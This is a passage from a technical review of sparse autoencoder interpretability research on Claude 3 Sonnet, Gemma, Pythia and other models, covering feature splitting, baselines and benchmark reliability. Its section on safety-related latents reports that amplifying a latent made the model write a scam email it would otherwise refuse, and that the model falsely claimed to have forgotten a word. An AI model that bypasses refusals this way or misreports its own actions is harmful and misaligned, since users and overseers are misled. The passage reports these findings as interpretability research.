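The dictionary with 512 latents has one latent for base64 text, which seems to fire on every token of it. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three that together cover about the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Of the three latents, one responds more to letters and another to digits. Both promote nearly the same next tokens, but the digit latent gives other digits much lower scores. This is because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits such as 8 and 9 into one token, "89", so a token with a single digit is never followed by another digit. Distinguishing letters from digits therefore helps to predict the next token even in a random string.

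The third latent followed no obvious rule, but its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, was a clue. When the researchers decoded the latent's top examples, they found ordinary readable text, which was absent from the top examples of the letter and digit latents. Nobody would have expected a tiny network to make this distinction, so it is hard to imagine anyone collecting labelled examples to probe for it.

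Latents for common words split in the same way. The smallest dictionary has a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem". A larger dictionary has one for "the" in machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". One large dictionary contains over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the". A latent in a larger dictionary can also combine parts of several latents from a smaller one, so the splits do not form a neat tree.

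There are two possible explanations for these many versions of "the". The network might represent "the" and the subject of the text separately, and the autoencoder might combine them because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two, as in the example of the red square. Or the network might have a direction for each combination, which would allow sharper predictions. Separate directions could only add their effects, with one promoting words that usually follow "the" and the other promoting words that are common in physics. Bricken and colleagues think the second explanation is at least partly right. It fits the more specific predictions found with larger dictionaries, but those predictions don't rule out the first explanation.

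If feature splitting mostly divides clusters of similar features more finely, a small dictionary roughly summarizes a large one, and researchers don't need to know the exact number of features. This conjecture is fairly optimistic, since later work on absorption found less orderly changes.

One large dictionary also contains a series of latents, not seen in small dictionaries, that fire in turn on the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which appears in many software licences. Each latent makes the next piece of the phrase more likely, and that piece then activates the next latent. The network has apparently memorised the wording, even though it has only 512 neurons. The smallest dictionary contains simpler loops, such as two latents that alternate to produce names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, with one firing on the capitals and the other on the underscores.

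### The same features in different models

A feature is less likely to be an accident of one autoencoder if it also appears in a separately trained network. For each latent in the main dictionary, Bricken and colleagues looked for the latent in the second transformer's dictionary that fired on the most similar tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two transformers' neurons in the same way.

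Two latents can fire on the same tokens but affect the network's output differently. The activations of the two Arabic latents have a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the scores of all possible next tokens have a correlation of only 0.23. The most extreme case is a pair of latents that fire on abbreviations for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their effects are negatively correlated. Both still strongly promote the full stop that comes next. The negative correlation comes from their small effects on all other tokens, which seem to be interference that differs between the networks. When the researchers weighted each latent's activation by its effect on the token that actually came next, latents that fired together mostly helped with the same predictions.

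The two transformers had the same design and training data, so this is the easiest test of whether different networks learn similar latents. The similarity could in principle reflect the text more than the networks, although a control with shuffled weights produced far fewer interpretable latents. Some evidence also comes from other models. Earlier work had found neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals in models with a different activation function, and an autoencoder trained on another model's residual stream had found a similar detector for German. Neel Nanda's replication on a different one-layer model also found many interpretable latents. Only 4% of them matched a single neuron well, and 92% were spread over more than ten neurons.

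### Several layers: the Pythia models

Cunningham and colleagues worked on models with several layers at about the same time. They compared latents with residual stream coordinates, random directions, principal components and the results of independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of 150 units of each kind, and the researchers scored these descriptions by simulation.

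The autoencoder's latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the autoencoder was hardly better than the alternatives. Autoencoders may work less well in late layers, or late latents may be easier to describe by their effects on the output, which the scoring ignored.

They also published the first five latents of one dictionary. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so these five are a useful check on hand-picked examples. The latent described as "instances of the letter 'W'" scored 0.55, and the one described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. The latent described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means its description was worse than none.

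The best individual example is a latent that fires on apostrophes. It also fires weakly on other punctuation. Ablating it mainly lowers the model's score for the token "s", which follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives. Other latents fire on the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't".

The researchers also ran a test that did not depend on descriptions, using the indirect-object task that Makelov and colleagues later studied on GPT-2. Pythia-410M had to complete a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to somebody, and the researchers copied in latent values from a version of the sentence with a different recipient. They needed to change fewer latents than principal components to move the model's predictions equally close to those for the other sentence, and the changes were smaller. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. But the sparser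 dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so the researchers could not get as close to the target predictions with them, however many latents they changed.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that sparse autoencoders could work on a large commercial model, which had been an open question in 2023. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The share of dead latents rose with dictionary size, from 2% to 35% to 65%, so the largest dictionary had only about 12 million working latents.

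The most famous latent in "Scaling Monosemanticity" responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 of its activations fitted this description. The strong activations fitted very well, while some weaker ones occurred on text about other bridges and tourist attractions. The latent also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained on text alone, and on sentences about it in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. These examples are only a spot check of the latent's sensitivity, because measuring it properly would require an unbiased collection of texts about the bridge, which Templeton and colleagues did not have.

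"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the latent for the bridge was held at ten times its highest observed value. The paper presents such results as compelling evidence that its descriptions of latents match how the model uses them. But that value is far above any that text produces, so the experiment shows that the direction can control the model and gives much weaker evidence about what it does at normal strength.

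Other latents went through more demanding tests. One fires on a Python function that misspells the variable "right" as "rihgt". The researchers had to work out what it was detecting:

- It also fires on the same mistake in the programming languages C and Scheme, so it is not specific to Python.
- It does not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it is not a general detector of typing errors.
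- It fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it covers more than misspelled code.

The researchers concluded that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code. Increasing its activation made the model invent an error message for correct code. Setting the activation to a large negative value made the model output what the faulty code would have produced without the mistake. Both effects matched the researchers' description of the feature, which they had already tried to disprove.

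Ablating a latent tests its effect without setting it to an extreme value. Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents whose ablation most lowered "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These are plausible intermediate steps, but they were hard to find by activation alone, since the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active and the California latent the 97th. When they asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, ablating the Bryant and Lakers latents still had large effects, but ablating the California and Los Angeles latents, which are irrelevant to this question, did not.

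This is strong evidence for one prompt, but Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is "somewhat cherry-picked". For some other prompts, they found only latents for the words of the question or the answer, and they suspect that the interesting computation in those cases happened in other layers.

Latents again did better than neurons in random samples, with Claude's descriptions predicting the activity of 100 latents significantly better than that of 100 neurons. For 82% of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so the autoencoder was not just reproducing individual neurons.

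**Latents related to safety.** The dictionaries contained latents for security flaws in code, backdoors, flattery, secrecy, manipulation, scam emails and biological weapons. Raising many of these latents had the expected effect. When the researchers set the latent for unsafe code to five times its maximum, the model wrote a program that reserved one byte too little memory for a string, a classic security flaw. When they raised the latent for scam emails, the model wrote a scam email, which it would otherwise have refused to do.

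In another case, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although it cannot do this. A latent for internal conflicts was active just before this answer. When the researchers set this latent to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget.

A latent for betrayal does not show that a model will betray anyone, because a model trained on many stories about betrayal needs some way to represent it. When people asked the model about itself, latents for dangerous AI and for ghosts became active, but a latent for dangerous AI might well fire while a model explains that its training was meant to make it harmless. Templeton and colleagues write that they have not shown any of these latents to be useful for safety, only that many seem plausible candidates. Judging a latent's relevance to safety requires knowing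 when it fires, and a list of top examples shows only part of that.

### Rare concepts

A concept can be missing from a dictionary even when the model can recall it. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. For each name, they looked at the five most active latents and had a person judge whether any of the generated descriptions singled out the borough. A poor description could make a latent seem absent, so the true figure might be somewhat higher.

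Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. With 12 million working latents, that frequency is slightly below one in 12 million tokens. Finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working latents, and probably proportionally more training data.

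Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary divide existing concepts more finely, and others represent new concepts. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. A group of earthquake latents appeared only in the two larger dictionaries, with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

This agrees with the experiments on artificial data, where autoencoders mostly recovered the common features. The reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can specify it together. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together pick out New York City, but someone searching a list of latents for that city would not find it. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They estimated that finding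 the rest with the methods of 2024 might take much more computation than training the model itself.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Outsiders could not check these results because Claude 3 Sonnet's weights are secret. Training a full set of autoencoders on an open model was too expensive for most academic groups. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders, with over 30 million latents in total, for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. They released more than 2,000 autoencoders if versions with different sparsity are counted. The project used over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

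Much of the research described so far, including the work on absorption, relies on this collection. One part of it, made for studying splitting, contains dictionaries of 16,000 to 524,000 latents trained on the same activations. Lieberum and colleagues left open whether their latents are real features. They noted that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of quality and listed "Do SAEs really find the 'true' concepts in a model?" among the open problems.

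Gemma Scope measures how much a model's loss rises when autoencoder reconstructions replace its activations. The loss rose least on mathematics problems, which are very formulaic, and most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. The paper suggests that the autoencoders may have seen too little text in languages other than English. Autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also worked on the chat version, where they raised the loss only slightly more than autoencoders trained on the chat version itself. The gap in squared error was larger. Fine-tuning may mostly change how strongly a model uses its existing features, while adding some new ones for chat that have little effect on the next token.

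*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the current collection, provides autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The autoencoders use Matryoshka training and an extra penalty on latents that fire too often. The dictionaries at selected depths have up to a million latents.

The new collection also includes crosscoders that span four layers of each model, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. When McDougall and colleagues tried to initialize these from the single-layer dictionaries, they kept getting latents from different layers that represented roughly the same concept. They had to filter out the duplicates, so the total number of latents in such a collection greatly overstates the number of distinct features.

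Every autoencoder for a base model in Gemma Scope 2 comes with a second version, trained further on the chat model's replies to real users' prompts. This addresses a weakness of the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, whose autoencoders were not trained on text in the model's chat format. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends the collection for studying jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. However, the team behind it has given fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders a lower priority, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

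## Checks against random baselines, repeated training and noisy scores

Annotators saw patterns even in random directions of BERT, so a latent that appears to represent Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge is not enough to show that the autoencoder discovered something. A dictionary's good average score could also come from the text, the test or the large number of latents. Researchers can check this by running the same tests on dictionaries or networks that had little chance to learn anything. They can also train the same autoencoder again, or score it twice.

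### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. They used three baselines:

- Frozen Decoder: the dictionary directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to switch each latent on.
- Frozen Encoder: the encoder rows stay random, so chance decides which contexts activate each latent. Training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.
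- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. If a step takes a direction past this limit, training moves it back.

They compared these baselines with ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using the same data and settings. In the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, the best baseline came close to full training on every measure. The baseline scored 0.79 and full training 0.85 for explained variance. In the same order, the scores were 0.87 and 0.90 for automated interpretation, 0.69 and 0.72 for sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing with RAVEL.

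These figures take whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. The BatchTopK results show this:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The Soft-Frozen dictionary leaves about 45% more variance unexplained than the fully trained one. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, full training significantly beat the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

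The result for automated interpretation is weak evidence about the dictionary directions, because a description predicts when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope autoencoder, giving each latent another latent's direction. The scores stayed at 0.79 for automated interpretation and 0.86 for sparse probing. The score on RAVEL, which edits the network through the decoder, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A baseline with a random decoder and a trained encoder should therefore do well on automated interpretation even if its directions are bad.

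The Frozen Encoder is the relevant baseline for that measure, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its BatchTopK latents scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Its sparse probing score of 0.64 is more worrying. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. An accuracy of 0.70 from a single-latent probe is therefore much less impressive than it seems when compared with guessing.

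For causal editing, leaving the model unchanged scores 0.5, so the Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is close to no effect. In the later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines nearly matched them there, but this is little evidence about the baselines or the trained dictionaries, because full training scored barely higher than leaving the model unchanged.

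That leaves the Soft-Frozen Decoder's success at causal editing in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, where it equalled full training.

### How much a nearly frozen direction can learn

Korznikov and colleagues attribute this success to what they call lazy training. After 5% of the training steps in one JumpReLU run, explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. They suggest that autoencoders mostly make small adjustments to a large random dictionary rather than discovering the network's own directions.

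A calculation like the earlier covering count supports this. The dictionary has 73,728 random starting directions in 2,304 dimensions, and the chance that any of them has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature direction is below 1 in 10^315. So almost certainly no Soft-Frozen latent can point exactly along a given feature.

It can still point a long way towards one, however. Let r be a latent's starting direction and v a feature direction perpendicular to it. The direction

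d = 0.8 r + 0.6 v

has unit length and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with r, so the rule allows it. Its cosine with the feature is 0.6. A random direction in this space typically has a cosine of 0.02 with v, and the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1. The baseline thus leaves plenty of room for learning, and its encoder has no restriction at all.

Even with the limit tightened to a required cosine of 0.95, a latent can still have a cosine of 0.31 with a feature. When Korznikov and colleagues tried this limit, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64, and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. They take the small drops in the last two as evidence that these measures don't require meaningful directions. The drops would also be small if a partly aligned direction were enough to pass the tests.

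The baselines show that directions far from any true feature can still score highly. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a judgment on sparse autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing its scores with theirs separately on each measure.

### Networks that never learned

Researchers can freeze parts of the autoencoder to test whether a score depends on what the dictionary learned. They can also randomise the language model to see whether the score depends on what that model learned.

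In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a control of this kind on a version of their one-layer transformer with shuffled weights. The latents they could interpret in this shuffled network mostly responded to single tokens. Automated scores also differed between the trained network and the shuffled one.

The later result seems to contradict this. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

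- the model as it was before its first training step
- a model with new random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place

As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared. They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped at every depth, while the noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for the trained and random models.

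How can a random network produce latents that are easy to describe? The input already has structure that a random network preserves. Suppose a token's embedding is a sparse sum of feature directions, x = Dz. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z,

which is a sparse sum with the same strengths z and new directions, the columns of WD. A dictionary can find these directions although the network has learned nothing. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that a random MLP can even make its input look sparser. They leave open which of these effects matters more in transformers.

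Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In trained models this entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it tended to stay low, so their latents mostly responded to one token or a few, as Bricken and colleagues had also seen.

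The automated scores do not reflect the difference because a latent for the word "file" is very easy to describe. A latent for sarcasm might score worse, even though it would reveal far more about the network. Entropy alone would not be a good replacement because the noise control also had high entropy. A latent is more convincing if it fires on many different tokens and its description still predicts when it fires.

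Model and dictionary size explain much of the remaining disagreement. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of their smaller models, and the gap between random and trained models narrowed only as the models grew. The dictionaries grew too, because each had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. Pythia-70M's dictionary had about 33,000 latents and Pythia-6.9B's had about 262,000. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionary could have a latent for every token. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary had 4,096 latents, and it described an MLP layer instead of the residual stream, which carries each token's embedding forward directly.

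Random networks did far worse in the chess and Othello experiments, where the scores depended on facts that a network has to work out from a list of moves. Tests on language models could do the same by using properties that can't be determined from any single token.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

If the data and the network determine the right dictionary, two training runs should reach it from different random starting points. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed, which sets the random starting weights.

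To compare the dictionaries, they paired each latent in one with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder rows and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. The dictionaries shared 42% of their latents by this standard, while dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

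Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders in all and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. This counts against the hopeful explanation that the network has many more features than the dictionary has latents, and each run finds a different sample. More runs should then find partners for most of the unshared latents. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only 0.58^8, or about 1%, would be unmatched after eight more runs. The dictionary seems to contain a stable part that most runs find and a large part that depends on the starting point.

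Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions, though on average they were harder to describe than the shared ones. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Someone who trains one autoencoder will therefore miss interpretable latents that another run would have found.

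Agreement between runs fell as dictionaries grew or as more latents could be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU and Gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, had found that over 90% of latents appeared in both runs.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. That is reasonable for the unshared latents, but the shared ones are evidence against the strongest version of lazy training. Two random starting directions are almost perpendicular. If two latents both moved towards the same feature, but only as far as the Soft-Frozen rule allows, their cosine would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. To reach 0.7, each would need a cosine of about 0.84 with the common direction, and therefore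 at most about 0.55 with its own starting point. The shared latents must therefore have moved far from where they started, towards a common direction.

Comparisons between dictionaries can be misleading if their starting weights are the same. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that all of its autoencoders started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains some of the similarity another study reported between dictionaries for neighbouring layers.

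Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should make agreement between training runs a standard criterion. If each run produces different latents, others will find it hard to build on a finding about one of them. Their measure pairs the latents of two dictionaries and averages the pairs' cosine similarities, much as MCC does when it compares a dictionary with known features. On artificial data, this average reliably indicated how well the dictionaries had recovered the true features. With suitable design choices, TopK autoencoders trained on a language model's activations reached 0.80, and closely matched latents tended to have similar descriptions.

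The average of 0.80 isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42% above, because it doesn't mean that 80% of latents are shared. But it does suggest that low agreement depends partly on how researchers train the autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also recommends reporting stability across seeds, together with the share of duplicated latents. It advises researchers to describe a dictionary as one valid approximation among several.

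Agreement between training runs does not prove that the features are correct, so low agreement is stronger evidence of a problem than high agreement is of success. Principal component analysis gives the same result every time, but under superposition it must miss most features. Two autoencoders can also have the same flaw, because the sparsity penalty encourages feature absorption in every run. Autoencoders trained on a random network could also find the same single-token latents in two runs.

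### Scoring the same autoencoder twice

A benchmark score also depends partly on chance, because the test may draw random latents, passages or training examples. In a 2026 audit of six SAEBench tests, Chanin measured this effect by scoring the same Gemma Scope autoencoder five times with different seeds, so all of the variation came from the test.

If s is the standard deviation over the five scores, two autoencoders scored once each must differ by about

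2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93 s

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for having estimated s from only five scores. For sparse probing with one latent, the threshold is 0.035. The gap of 0.03 between full training and the Frozen Decoder is smaller than that. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which helps, but a test this noisy can easily make a real difference look like a tie.

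Noise was worst for targeted probe perturbation. With ten latents zeroed, the smallest reliable difference was about 0.04, which was larger than the average score of 0.025.

Chanin then followed four quite different autoencoders through training on 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction improved steadily, but scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell when the tests zeroed 500 latents. With the standard ten latents, the spurious correlation removal score still fell for two of the four. The falling scores could mean that the tests are flawed, or that training improves reconstruction while making latents worse at separating concepts.

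Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on *SynthSAEBench*, artificial data whose true features are known, and added a perfect dictionary. The perfect dictionary contained the 4,096 most frequent true directions, and its latents always had the correct values. On spurious correlation removal with ten latents, it ranked below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. With 500 latents, scores on this test had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how closely the dictionaries matched the true directions, so better dictionaries tended to score lower. For targeted probe perturbation with ten latents, the correlation was about zero.

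Sparse probing did much better. For features that the dictionaries had room to represent, its scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with how well the dictionaries matched the true directions. However, the scores bunched near the top. With 16 latents, nearly every dictionary detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the dictionaries' average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

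| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Follows the true features in artificial data | Notices a shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.76 | 0.004 | Not tested separately | No |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.72 | 0.035 | Yes | No |
| Automated interpretation | 0.84 | 0.016 | Cannot be tested | No |
| RAVEL, Disentangle score | 0.71 | 0.004 | Cannot be tested | Yes |
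| Spurious correlation removal, ten latents | 0.17 | 0.031 | Unreliably | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation, ten latents | 0.03 | 0.04 | No | Yes |

Chanin found the larger version of sparse probing the most reliable. It uses 113 datasets instead of the original five and tunes its probes more carefully. RAVEL's Disentangle score also had little noise, and automated interpretation was steady enough for most comparisons. But RAVEL and automated interpretation need real text or a real model, so nobody can check them against artificial features.

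Even the best test has limits, as the last column of the table shows. Sparse probing uses only the latents' values, so a dictionary could pass it with every decoder direction wrong. Anyone who wants to steer a model, or to trace how a latent affects later layers, also needs a test that uses the decoder.

Small improvements are especially hard to confirm. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, with three seeds each, and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven showed reliable differences between the variants: four measures of reconstruction, the larger version of sparse probing with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's Disentangle score. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Papers that propose a slightly better autoencoder often rely on differences of this size, so some reported progress may be due to chance.

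### The latents that contribute most

An average over latents can also hide a problem, because some latents contribute far more than others. Zhang and Wang studied more than 600 autoencoders with thousands of latents each, and found that the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. In some autoencoders they supplied over 30%. If those few latents are hard to interpret, much of every explanation that uses them is also hard to interpret.

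Zhang and Wang define an "atomic interpretable unit" as one that an explanation can refer to without dividing it further. From this definition they derive five requirements: latents should not duplicate each other, mix concepts or stay dead; the dictionary should cover every concept; and only a few latents should be active at once.

To test for mixed concepts, the researchers sort the latents into four groups by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation. In a test called DAME, a language model then reads a description of a latent and three passages on which the latent is weakly, moderately and strongly active, and has to order the passages by activation strength. Random guessing would be right one time in six. DAME can catch errors that a yes-or-no test misses. In one check with 80 artificial features, the researchers compared the correct description with one that swapped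 moderate and strong activations. DAME scored the correct description higher in all 80 cases, while yes-or-no tests did so in at most 22.

The judge got the order right for 61.8% of questions about the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The average difference is small, but it was about six points for BatchTopK autoencoders and did not appear in Gated or JumpReLU ones. The deficit remained when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fired equally often. This comparison helps control for breadth, which could make a dominant latent's strength harder to predict from a short description even if the latent represented only one thing. The deficit also appeared in 210 autoencoders trained on artificial data, where they could check the concepts without a language model.

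The dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, defined as pairs of latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Latents in the most dominant quarter had a median of 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

Some of these pairs fire in different places but have nearly the same effect on the model's output, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but they fired together on only 7. Their encoder rows had a cosine similarity of 0.21 and their decoder directions 0.74. When the researchers pushed the model along each direction, the effects on its output had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

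Latents with similar directions can be useful. Bricken and colleagues' base64 latents for letters and digits had similar directions, but the distinction helped predict the next token. Sharding is a problem when the network has one variable and the dictionary splits it by the surrounding words. Someone explaining the network would then name a different latent in each context and miss that the network was doing the same thing every time. Of the decoder-aligned pairs that Zhang and Wang examined, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions, which makes them candidates for sharding. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly where the other did. Zhang and Wang recommend checking the dominant latents separately for mixed meanings and for near-duplicates before using a dictionary to trace or change a model's behaviour.

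## Comparisons with simpler methods for detecting and steering known concepts

A dictionary can outperform its random controls and still be poorly suited to a particular task. For a concept that people can name, the obvious alternatives are a probe trained on labelled examples to detect it and a prompt to make the model express it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared sparse autoencoders with such methods, and the simpler methods usually performed better. How much this counts against dictionaries depends on how each study chose its latents and baselines.

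### Detecting a concept from the last token

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. SAEBench later adopted these tasks as its larger sparse probing test, the one Chanin found most reliable. The researchers ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and trained classifiers on the activation at the last token.

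The autoencoder probes were k-sparse probes like SAEBench's, with 16 or 128 latents. Five other methods used the activations directly, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks. The score was the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

With so many tasks and dictionaries, some autoencoder probe will score best on some task by luck. The researchers therefore simulated a practitioner's choice. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without, and compared the two picks on new test data. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score.

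They expected dictionaries to help more when the data were poor, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents has less room to fit accidents. They tried four such conditions:

- Scarce data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Unbalanced classes: positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- Noisy labels: they flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- Distribution shift: on eight tasks the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

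With scarce or unbalanced data, adding the autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting, although the selection procedure chose them for up to 40 tasks. Validation data are unreliable when labels are noisy or the test texts differ from the training texts, so the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression under those two conditions. Logistic regression did better on average in both.

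A single latent used to detect the phrase "living room" in texts failed under distribution shift. Its AUC was 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent's description was sensible but did not indicate that it covered only English.

Among eight autoencoder designs published over about 14 months, newer ones tended to get slightly higher probing scores, but the trend was not statistically significant.

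Real labelling errors gave a more mixed result. On a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the combined vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. When Kantamneni and colleagues took these votes as correct, a single latent for ungrammatical text was about as accurate overall as logistic regression but much better on the mislabelled sentences, so it must have done worse on the rest. A classifier with one latent has little capacity to learn either the labellers' mistakes or the finer points they got right.

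### Reading every token

Earlier work at Anthropic found that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. The autoencoder probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. This helps when the evidence is a single word early in a long passage, because the last token's activation may contain little information about that word.

The ordinary probes in that comparison used the maximum of each activation coordinate across the text, just as the SAE probes used the maximum of each latent. This put the ordinary probes at a disadvantage. A latent is usually zero, so a high value anywhere in the text suggests that its concept occurred, whereas a residual stream coordinate mixes many features, so its maximum is only weak evidence for any one of them.

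Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better baseline. With last-token probes on both sides, the autoencoder won in 2.2% of cases. When only the autoencoder probe could use the whole text, it won in 19.6%. They then trained an ordinary probe with two learned directions, q and v:

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q).

Here x_t is the activation at token t. The direction q determines how much weight each token gets, and v measures the evidence for the concept at that token. When the choice between last-token and whole-text probes was available on both sides of the comparison, the autoencoder's win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of its apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

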